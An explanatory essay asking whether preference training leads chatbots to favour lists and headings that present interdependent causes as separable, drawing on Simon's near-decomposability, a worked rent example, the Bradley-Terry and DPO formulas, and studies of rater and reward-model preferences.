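# Do preference-trained language models make problems look more neatly decomposable than they are?

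## What it means for a problem to be decomposable, and how preference training works

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Later, in a step called preference training, they adjust it to produce the kind of answer people choose when they see two side by side. The resulting chatbots often answer broad questions with structured formatting (headings, bullet points, numbered lists, tables and bold labels) instead of connected paragraphs. This habit may affect only the appearance of answers, or it may also lead models to present a problem as a set of separate parts when the parts depend on one another.

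Asked why a city's rents rose, a chatbot might reply with five numbered factors: employers hired thousands of newcomers, the zoning code limited building, construction costs climbed, landlords turned flats into holiday lets, and high interest rates kept would-be buyers renting. All five can be true, but the list can still mislead because the effect of one factor may depend on the others. The hiring might have barely moved rents if the city had been free to build, and the zoning code might have had little effect until the newcomers came. Holiday lets raise rents most where nobody can build replacements. A reader who treats the five factors as independent will expect removing any one to undo its share of the rise, when it might undo almost none of the rise or nearly all of it.

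### Near-decomposable systems

The terms "decomposable" and "nearly decomposable" come from the American social scientist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon took a complex system to be one with many parts that interact "in a nonsimple way", and asked when an analyst can study the parts one at a time. He called a thin gas decomposable because its molecules exert so little force on one another that a physicist can treat each as if it were alone. As the gas gets denser, it becomes nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between its parts are weak but no longer negligible.

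Simon's main illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their average temperatures in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

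A problem is decomposable when someone can treat its parts one at a time and add up the results with little error. Decomposability is therefore a matter of degree, and Simon wrote that the number of systems that qualify depends on how accurate the approximation must be.

He also thought the favourable case was common, and argued for this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have a thousand parts. One builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts and stays in business. The other goes out of business because his unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he stops to answer the phone. By analogy, most complex systems in nature should be made of stable subsystems, because those had time to form. If that is right, splitting a problem into parts is often a good way to start, and a chatbot that does so is following good practice.

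The argument is weaker for questions like the one about rents. Simon conceded that important systems without this structure might largely escape our observation and understanding, so the systems we know best may be a skewed sample. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary, calls his picture of social life "significantly incomplete" beside later work on complex adaptive systems. Within economics, Simon made an exception for household consumption, of which housing is a large part, because it has strong links to most other parts of the economy.

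### A worked example

The same idea can be put as a formula. For two factors, A and B:

outcome = baseline + effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B

An interaction between two factors is the part of the outcome that depends on both jointly and can't be credited to either alone. Five factors have five single-factor terms and 26 interaction terms: ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and one set of all five. A list of the five factors covers only the single-factor terms. The interaction terms may all be close to zero, or they may account for most of the outcome.

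Suppose factor A is a hiring boom, factor B is a cap on new building, and the outcome is monthly rent in hundreds of dollars. In this invented example, rent is 10 with neither factor. A boom alone raises it to 12, because builders keep up with demand. A cap alone raises it to 11, because few people are looking for homes. With both, rent is 22.

| | Actual rent | Separate gains added up | Best additive fit |
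|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Boom only | 12 | 12 | 14.25 |
| Cap only | 11 | 11 | 13.25 |
| Both | 22 | 13 | 19.75 |

Adding the separate gains of 2 and 1 to the baseline of 10 gives a prediction of 13 for a city with both. The true figure is 22, so interaction accounts for 9 of the 12 points by which rent rose. Compounding the gains as percentages, 20% and 10%, still predicts only 13.2. By this measure, the problem is far from decomposable.

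Analysis of variance, the standard statistical way to divide an outcome among its causes, makes the interaction look much smaller. It finds the additive rule that best fits all four cells, shown in the last column of the table. That rule gives the boom an effect of 6.5 and the cap an effect of 5.5, and misses every cell by 2.25. Single-factor effects account for about 78% of the variance across the four cells, and the interaction for 22%. But 6.5 is only the average of the boom's two actual effects, which are 2 where there is no cap and 11 where there is one.

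The 78% depends partly on the mix of cities, and assumes that all four kinds are equally common. If the two factors occur independently and the rule that produces the rents stays the same, the single-factor share rises to 96% when each factor is present in nine cities out of ten, and falls to 62% when each is present in one out of ten.

Geneticists have argued over this gap for decades. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive effects typically account for over half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often for close to all of it. This can be true even when genes interact extensively. Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, estimated the effects of 11 pairs of gene regions on the flowers of a wild monkeyflower. They found abundant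 interactions but still concluded that most of the variance was likely to be additive.

The explanation is the order in which the terms are fitted. Huang and Mackay (2016) point out in *Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* that the usual method attributes as much variance as possible to the additive terms and only the remainder to interactions. When they used a coding that fits interactions between pairs of genes first, the interaction terms captured most of the variance in most cases, even when the simulated genes acted purely additively. In real data on human height, interaction terms for randomly paired genetic variants explained at least as much variance as the additive terms had. A large additive share is therefore poor evidence that causes act separately.

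Sometimes the interaction can't be distinguished from error. The statistician Gelman gives an example with five treatments at eight airports and one measurement for each combination. The model has an average, a term for each treatment, a term for each airport and an error term, so the interaction becomes part of the error.

Which measure matters depends on the question. The additive rule may work well for predicting rents across many cities, but it doesn't explain why rents rose in one particular city. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes that when genes and environment are entangled, it makes no sense to single out either one for credit in a single case. The same reasoning applies to rents. People mostly ask chatbots about single cases, wanting to know why something happened or what to do about it, and for those questions the prediction of 13 is the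 relevant error.

All this arithmetic depends on agreement about the outcome and the list of factors. In their 1973 paper *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described problems where that agreement fails and called them wicked problems. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, no clear finishing point, and no solution that one can try and then undo. Poverty was one of their examples. Tracing it to a weak regional economy, poor schooling or ill health already means picking a remedy, so the analyst cannot settle the list of causes first and weigh them afterwards. Rents are at least partly like this. People disagree about whether high rents are a housing problem, a wage problem or a sign of a thriving city, and choosing any list of factors means taking a side.

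### Three claims that need separate evidence

The suspicion about chatbots combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the people who rate answers prefer structured formatting, that models trained on their choices describe problems as more separable than they are, and that readers believe those descriptions.

Many records of people's choices bear on the claim about raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that when only one of two answers in a sample of training data was structured, raters had picked it 65.5% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar preference. Raw records cannot show that the formatting caused these choices, because an answer with bullet points may also be longer or better informed. Testing the claim requires two versions of the same answer, rewritten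 to differ mainly in a single feature, such as whether it uses a list or prose.

To show that models misdescribe problems, a researcher has to know how strongly the parts of a problem interact, from an experiment, a simulation or a formula like the one for rents. Someone then has to read the model's answers, because counting bullet points doesn't show whether an answer mentions an interaction. Even a list can include the sentence "the cap only matters when there is a boom", and an essay can leave it out. To attribute the error to preference training, the researcher also has to compare the same model before and after that stage. Human answers to the same questions help too, because consultants and textbook authors were listing factors long before chatbots did, and a model could have learned the habit from them.

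Measuring the effect on readers requires an experiment with readers. One could give some of them the list and others connected prose with the same content, tell everyone that rent is 10 with neither factor, 12 with a boom and 11 with a cap, and ask what it is with both. A reader who answers 13 has treated the two effects as additive. The experiment should also record how confident readers are, because those who are sure of a wrong answer are less likely to check it. This would show their calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. The list may also mislead readers less than suspected, if they supply the missing connections from what they already know about cities.

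### How preference training works

A model trained only to predict the next word does not really answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that turns such a model into a chatbot, gives the example of a model that is given a question about the capital of France and may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers first train the model on many examples of questions with good answers, which is called instruction tuning, and then move on to preference training.

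Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a rater chose. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If two accounts of rising rents both treat the causes as separate, the rater still has to pick one, and the label doesn't record what both left out.

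From many such pairs developers train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number for any answer. The link between numbers and choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, then

chance that a rater chooses answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the answer the rater chose. The score combines accuracy, tone and layout in one number. A 65.5% preference, like the one for structure, corresponds to a lead of about 0.64,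 whether raters liked the bullets or the better content that came with them.

The model in training, called the policy, then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, learning by trial and reward. Left unchecked, the policy would wander into odd text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for drift from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

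maximise: average reward − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves some variety in the answers.

This goal has an exact solution. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to answer a question with a list or with prose, and the list's reward is higher by the 0.64 above. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the list 65.5% of the time, as often as raters chose it. With β at 0.1, a value that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, it writes the list 99.8% of the time. Real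 training runs may not reach the ideal, and real models choose among far more than two answers. But the method favors higher reward rather than a match to the proportions in which people choose, so a mild preference can become a near-certainty when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is small.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be calculated from the ideal policy. Up to a constant for each prompt, it is β times the logarithm of how much more likely an answer is under that policy than under the starting model. Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels and developers can train the policy directly on the pairs. Each training step makes the whole chosen answer more likely and the whole rejected answer less likely, including any bullet points.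 The change is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at summaries and single-turn dialogue, and it is much simpler to run.

The rater can also be an AI judge, a language model asked to say which of two answers is better. Developers use AI judges both to label training pairs and to rank finished models, in large part because they cost less. Lambert puts a human judgment at a dollar or more and an AI one at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are more consistent but also more biased. If a judge consistently favoured tidy formatting, that bias would pass into the training data. Since late 2024 developers have also given judges rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria for a particular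 prompt, often with a weight for each. One published prompt for writing rubrics requires every criterion to be "atomic". Judging by rubric therefore divides quality into parts, whatever the question is about.

Preference training is now one stage among several, which makes its effects hard to isolate. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early pattern, used about 10,000 instruction examples, then a reward model trained on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Tülu 3, a fully documented open model from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Many 2026 recipes involve training several specialist models and merging their skills into one. Lambert credits preference training with the change from an early chatbot's one-sentence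 advice on sleeping better to a modern reply with headings, numbered steps and bullet points. But he also describes instruction tuning as the stage that teaches formatting. Most of Tülu 3's instruction examples were synthetic, drawn from models such as GPT-4o that had already been through preference training, so a model can learn to favor lists before its own preference training begins.

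## Which answers human raters choose

Preference training can teach a model only the tastes that show in raters' choices. Several large collections of these choices are public, and researchers have analyzed them to work out what the raters were responding to. The best known comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Anthropic published another, HH-RLHF, in 2022. PRISM contains people's conversations with models about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Raters for Community Alignment received the same instructions, but a single model wrote four answers to each prompt, reflecting different values.

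In most of these collections, raters tend to prefer answers with structured formatting. The size of this preference depends heavily on how it is estimated. For Arena alone, estimates of the win-rate advantage range from about four points to 19.

### Features drawn from the answers themselves

Most studies of raters test a feature that someone already suspects matters, such as length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the features from the data. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtracted one answer's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference from about four of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature in words, based on five pairs where the feature was strong. A second model tested that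 description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped any feature that failed.

Only then did they bring in the raters' choices. For each feature they fitted

chance that a rater chooses answer 1 = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Because word count has its own term, β estimates what the feature adds between answers of equal length. The researchers converted β into a change in win rate. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so most of what remains is open-ended, like the question about rents.

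| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | No lists or multiple options | +6 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Free prose without an outline or letter template | −35 | 10% |
| PRISM | One high-level answer without lists or steps | +5 | 16% |

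The 48-point penalty for prose is the largest effect of any feature in Community Alignment. Of the two small positive effects, the one for Arena may be noise, since only seven of the 22 features there had a statistically significant effect. It also measures something other than the absence of Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold. An answer can have headings and bold text and still commit to one line of argument. Arena's voters may like the look of a structured answer without wanting a menu of options.

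HH-RLHF is missing from the table because none of its 24 features concerns headings or lists. This doesn't show that its raters were indifferent to formatting, because a dataset can reveal a preference only about something that differs between the paired answers.

Raters also disagree more about lists than about any other feature measured. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient for each rater. The coefficient for preferring prose over lists averaged −0.37, meaning that raters favored lists on average, and its standard deviation was 0.42. The next largest standard deviation for any feature was 0.22. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. This figure seems to come from the fitted distribution rather than a count of raters, because a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has about 19% of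 its area above zero. The preference also varied with age, education and gender. A reward model that gives each answer the same score for everyone will tend to learn the majority's preference, which is one argument for personalized formatting.

### How often the more structured answer wins

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took the more usual route and started from a list of 40 traits. For each pair of answers, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, said which one showed more of a trait, or that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then compared those verdicts with the human choices, using a measure they call strength:

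strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait favors one answer over the other. The other term, κ (Cohen's kappa), is agreement beyond chance. With two answers in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so κ is twice the agreement rate minus one. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the trait does not help predict the choices.

In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, "more structured formatting" had the highest strength of all 40 traits, at 0.17. One answer was more structured than the other in 7,082 pairs, and the κ of 0.24 means that voters picked the more structured answer in about 62% of them. That is close to the 65.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward-model training data.

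Multiplying by relevance keeps rare traits from topping the ranking. For example, offensiveness has a κ of 0.74 in the Arena sample but applies to only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. But the same multiplication can hide a strong preference in a collection where few answers have any structure. Undoing it changes the results for the three collections the researchers compared (MultiPref is a set of conversations rated by both experts and non-experts).

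| Dataset | Strength | Pairs where structure differs | More structured answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 71% | 62% |
| MultiPref | 0.23 | 47% | 75% |
| PRISM | 0.09 | 20% | 73% |

PRISM has the lowest strength, yet its raters followed structure more often than Arena's voters did when they had the chance.

Expertise made little difference in MultiPref, where two experts and two non-experts rated every pair. The strength of structured formatting was 0.22 and 0.23 in the two sets of expert choices and 0.25 and 0.26 in the two non-expert sets. Both groups chose the more structured answer roughly three times in four. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb, but if they do, the experts relied on nearly the same ones.

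These figures don't control for length, and "more verbose" ranks just behind structure in the Arena sample, at 0.16. Factual correctness ranks third, at 0.11, but it was measured less reliably. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand. Where both they and Gemini found a difference, they agreed on which answer was more structured 89% of the time and on which was more factually correct 64% of the time. Gemini also tended to label the same answers structured and correct. Perhaps better answers do have more structure, or perhaps structure influenced Gemini's labels for correctness as well as the human raters' choices.

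The researchers used the same method to compare ten models with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 500 prompts from Arena. A positive number means a model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o. They repeated the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the annotator, in case Gemini judged other Gemini models differently.

| Model | Structured formatting, Gemini as annotator | Structured formatting, Claude as annotator | Numbered lists, Gemini as annotator |
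|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.42 | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.21 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.47 | −0.54 | −0.40 |

Google's models were the most structured, and Anthropic's became more structured with each release tested. OpenAI's chat models became less structured after GPT-5, which suggests that a developer can resist raters' preference for structure, or at least that this preference doesn't alone determine how a model writes. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Different kinds of structure don't always increase together. As the last column shows, Claude Opus 4.7 used fewer numbered lists than GPT-4o, although it used more formatting overall.

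Competition on Arena may have led to an extreme version of the habit. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental variant of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena and released a different version to the public. The Arena variant used more bold and italics than the public one, a difference with a strength of 0.96 on a scale that goes up to 1. It also gave longer, more enthusiastic answers.

### Arena's own correction for style

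The people who run Arena had a practical reason to separate style from substance, because they use the votes to rank models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, extends the Bradley-Terry formula. Each model has a strength β, and each of four style features has a coefficient γ:

chance that model A beats model B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. Each z compares the two answers:

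z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

LMSYS then rescales z so that the four coefficients are comparable. Dividing the difference by the sum makes it proportional. A 20-token difference gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the exercise in April 2025 and added emoji counts and emotional tone.

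| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, formatting and length | 2025, with emojis and tone added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length has the largest effect, and LMSYS call the formatting effects "second order". If one unit in the regression is one standard deviation, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead on length wins 56% of the time, while an answer one unit ahead on lists alone wins 50.8%. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out of the regression, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from their association with longer answers.

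Tone mattered about as much as headings. Chen and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.0285 for a very positive tone and 0.0290 for headings. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

Even small coefficients can change a model's rank a lot if its formatting differs sharply from that of other models. Adjusting for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 8th, whereas adjusting for length alone raised it only to 14th. Adjusting for both lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th.

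Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies much the same method to people in the middle of ordinary conversations. The company's chat application occasionally shows users a second reply, from a different model, and asks which they prefer. Most of these users are casual; about 60% had made three comparisons or fewer. They too favored longer and more heavily formatted answers. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often answered without Markdown, and they ranked lower. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th place to 5th and improved o4-mini's score, though o4-mini stayed in 12th place.

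Users in Showdown also "preferred" answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but also allows that something outside the regression may explain the result. Slow answers may have had other qualities that users liked. So these coefficients, including a positive one for formatting, may not reflect users' tastes.

### Why the estimates differ

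Movva and colleagues and LMSYS both studied Arena and controlled for length, but Movva and colleagues found a 19-point advantage for Markdown, while LMSYS considered its effect minor. A rough conversion shows that their different scales alone don't explain the gap. In LMSYS's 2024 regression with length included, the three formatting coefficients add up to 0.074. At equal length, moving from one unit behind to one unit ahead on all three raises an answer's chance of winning from about 48% to 52%, or just under four points. If the regression leaves out length, the gain is between ten and eleven points.

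Much of the remaining gap may come from the β terms, which LMSYS use to give every model its own strength. If a good model uses Markdown in nearly every answer, its usual advantage is attributed to the model, and the formatting coefficient has to be estimated from answers where models format more or less than usual. Movva and colleagues have no term for which model wrote the answer, so if stronger models also format more, some of their strength is included in the 19 points. Conversely, if voters rate a model highly partly because of its constant formatting, LMSYS may attribute the effect of that formatting to the model.

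The two studies also measure formatting differently. Movva and colleagues' Arena feature combines headings, lists and bold, and relies on embeddings that may also reflect how well organized an answer is. LMSYS count symbols and split the effect of formatting among three features that tend to occur together. The studies handle length differently too. A raw difference in word count treats 500 against 520 words like 20 against 40, so some of the effect of length may be attributed to Markdown. Finally, LMSYS kept the coding and mathematics questions that Movva and colleagues removed.

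Whether to control for length also depends on the question. Headings and bullets add length themselves, and using a list can lead a writer to add another item. Controlling for length makes sense when asking whether voters prefer lists among answers of the same length. It calls for more caution when predicting what a model will learn from the votes, because length still varies in the training data. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if that feature didn't cause the voters' choices.

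In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the candidate answers, so better models' tendency to use lists cannot explain the 48-point penalty for prose. The answers still differed in the values they expressed and the advice they gave, and some of that variation may be correlated with their form.

None of these analyses compares two versions of one answer that differ mainly in format, so better content could also explain the raters' choices. LMSYS give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. But raters are not dependable judges of content. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When each quality was rated separately, language models' judgments improved, but crowd workers' judgments did not improve significantly.

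### Uncertainty, clarifying questions and balance

Formatting is only part of tidiness. A careful answer about rents might begin with a question about which city the user means, or include an admission that nobody knows how much the zoning code contributed. Raters' choices in several preference datasets would discourage such an answer.

Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, answers that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly have a win rate 14 points lower. Answers that give direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question have a win rate seven points higher. In Arena, cautious, noncommittal answers have a win rate 21 points lower. On Reddit, where upvotes stand in for raters' choices, definitive answers have a win rate eight points higher.

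These features mix honest doubt with evasion. A reply that says only "it's hard to say" is unhelpful, and raters have good reason to reject it. In HH-RLHF, specific and actionable detail, including targeted clarifying questions, is associated with a gain of six points, so the raters may have objected mainly to vague questions. The researchers worry that a model trained on these choices will learn to avoid uncertainty altogether. The HH-RLHF results also call for some caution because the 32 features explain the raters' choices poorly, achieving only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% for Arena.

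PRISM's raters had more complicated preferences. Answers gained nine points for discussing religion neutrally and nine for a neutral, nonpartisan tone, and lost eight for asserting definitive opinions. But they also lost 14 points for refusing to give any opinion on a controversial topic and ten for expressing uncertainty instead of answering. The raters seem to have wanted an answer with some balance in it, though failing to present both sides' arguments had no measurable effect.

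Community Alignment comes closest to addressing interaction. Framing an answer as dependent on the user's preferences and circumstances, rather than as a definite recommendation, gained it about one point, which is practically neutral. Some raters clearly liked such answers. One rater, comparing replies about the language level that different jobs require, praised an answer that distinguished everyday work from senior and research posts, and called another "too strict".

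The same raters favored concrete, practical suggestions by 36 points over answers that recast the question as an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. The rejected answers often changed the subject, so this preference isn't clear evidence that the raters dislike complexity. For example, when a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one answer told them to put sustainability first. In one pair of answers about what was driving the growth of remote work, one discussed personal wellbeing and the other discussed the environment. Neither related its cause to any other, so the rater could only choose between single causes.

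Saying that an answer depends on the user's circumstances is also different from saying that causes depend on one another. The second can be said without hedging, as in "The cap only matters when there is a boom." None of the 32 features that Movva and colleagues list describes whether an answer explains how its factors affect one another. Either the paired answers seldom differed in this respect or the features were too coarse to capture it. The penalties for uncertainty therefore show that a model is likely to lose votes when it expresses an interaction as a hedge, such as "it's complicated" or "it depends", but not that raters dislike interactions themselves.

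### Whether raters choose lists because they are easier to use

A defender of the raters could reply that they prefer lists because lists are easier to follow, not because they are biased, and that a model that learns to write lists is learning to be useful.

Some raters say they chose an answer for its structure. Community Alignment asked some of its raters to explain their choices. One, reading about a coastal bicycle tour, picked the answer with numbered stages because "the list format helps me better read and understand" the route. Another praised the most structured answer because the request was for a plot outline. Such explanations are somewhat informative. In a sample of 5,000, a language model judged that 60% mentioned at least one of the four features most active in the pair of answers, against 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. But people often misjudge their own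 reasons, so a rater's mention of a feature doesn't show that it decided the choice.

A list reflects the real structure of the answer to both of those requests, since the stages of a route and the acts of a plot come in order. If raters preferred lists only because they are easier to use, the preference should be strong for routes, recipes and outlines, and much weaker for questions about why something happened or what is right.

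PRISM provides a partial test, because a discussion of abortion or religion has few steps to follow. Its raters still chose the more structured answer 73% of the time when two answers differed in structure, which counts against the reply. But once Movva and colleagues controlled for length, PRISM answers without lists or steps did five points better, which supports the reply. Both results can hold if the raters wanted fuller answers and the fuller ones happened to have more structure. None of these analyses tests the reply directly by estimating the effect of formatting separately for procedures and explanations, with length held fixed.

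Raters disagree, which suggests that ease of use varies from person to person. Some of the 18% who lean towards paragraphs may find connected prose easier to follow. The preference for slow answers in Showdown, if real, suggests that people respond to signs of effort as well as convenience. Headings could be another such sign.

The reply is probably right about many requests. But raters vote soon after reading, before they have acted on the advice, so they are judging how useful an answer seems. An answer can also be easy to use but wrong about how its parts combine. Someone who wants to know why rents rose may prefer five bullet points to a paragraph because they are quicker to read, even if the bullet points leave out how the causes interact.

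## How reward models and AI judges score structure

Because a reward model will score any text, researchers can test how one feature of an answer affects its score. They change that feature, score both versions and attribute the difference to the change. The two versions form an edited pair. Researchers can't run this test on past Chatbot Arena votes, because they can't ask a past visitor to vote again on the same answer without its bullet points.

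Tests on edited pairs show that most reward models and AI judges strongly favor structured formatting. In the study that compared reward models with people on the most features, people favored structure just as much. The models differed from people much more on vagueness, defined there as making many broad points instead of a few specific ones.

### Why researchers edit answers twice

The simplest way to check whether a reward model favors lists is to compare the average scores of answers with and without them, but those answers also differ in other ways, as they do in the raw records of raters' choices. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a collection where the most negative texts also have the most typos. A reward model that penalizes typos would then seem to penalize negativity. Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help, because negativity and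 typos would still occur together.

Reading two answers and guessing why a reward model scored one higher is unreliable. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o suggest features that might explain such differences in score. They then tested whether adding each feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered that answer's score. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. When the researchers trained a model on the results of such tests, 38% to 48% of its suggestions passed. Some suggestions may have failed because the edits were poor, but a plausible explanation of a score is still weak evidence until someone tests it.

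Editing has a problem of its own. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it changes things nobody asked it to change. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when told to leave everything else alone. The RATE procedure deals with this by rewriting twice. For lists, it would go like this:

1. Take an answer in list form, such as the five numbered causes of rising rents.
2. Have a language model rewrite it as prose and change nothing else.
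3. Have the model turn that prose back into a list, again changing nothing else.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the prose score from the list score, ignoring the original.
5. Do the same in reverse for answers that began as prose, and average all the differences.

Both texts in the comparison have now been through the rewriter, so any typos are gone from both.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change the score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives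 an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's stray changes don't depend on the direction of the edit. This is doubtful for lists. Turning a list into prose often means adding connecting words such as "because" or "which meant", and turning prose into a list often means cutting them, so the two versions may differ in content as well as layout. The proof also assumes that the score decomposes into a sum of two parts, one depending on the feature and the other on the stray changes, with no interaction between them. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as conditions that guarantee the method works, not as facts about every reward model. They also note that nobody has an objective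 standard for a good rewrite, so researchers have to read the rewrites and judge for themselves.

### Structure, where reward models match people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure to compare models with people on five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote every answer to increase the feature and then rewrote the result to reduce it. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the two rewrites, and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them. Three people also compared each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human choice.

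The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, their strongest preference for any feature, and people chose it equally often. The models also disagreed with people least about structure, at a rate of about 15% in the main results and 12.6% in a later part of the paper, compared with an average of 39.4% across all five features. By contrast, the models favored the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people favored it in only 33.7%. The models favored the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%.

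So the reward models seem to have learned a real human preference for structure. All four learned from the collection of preference pairs in which raters had favored structure 65.5% of the time. It is less clear why people chose the structured version so much more often in the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is easier to notice when little else differs. Their instructions to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses" may also have contributed. Majority voting also raises the rate. If each person independently picked the structured version 80% of the time, the majority of three would pick it about 90% of the time.

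The low disagreement is good evidence that reward models and people both generally favor structure, but weak evidence that they agree about which questions call for it. If a model and a human majority each picked the structured version 89.5% of the time without considering the question, they would still disagree on only 19% of pairs (2 × 0.895 × 0.105). The actual figure, 12.6% to 15%, is only a little lower, and with 100 pairs it has a margin of error of about seven points.

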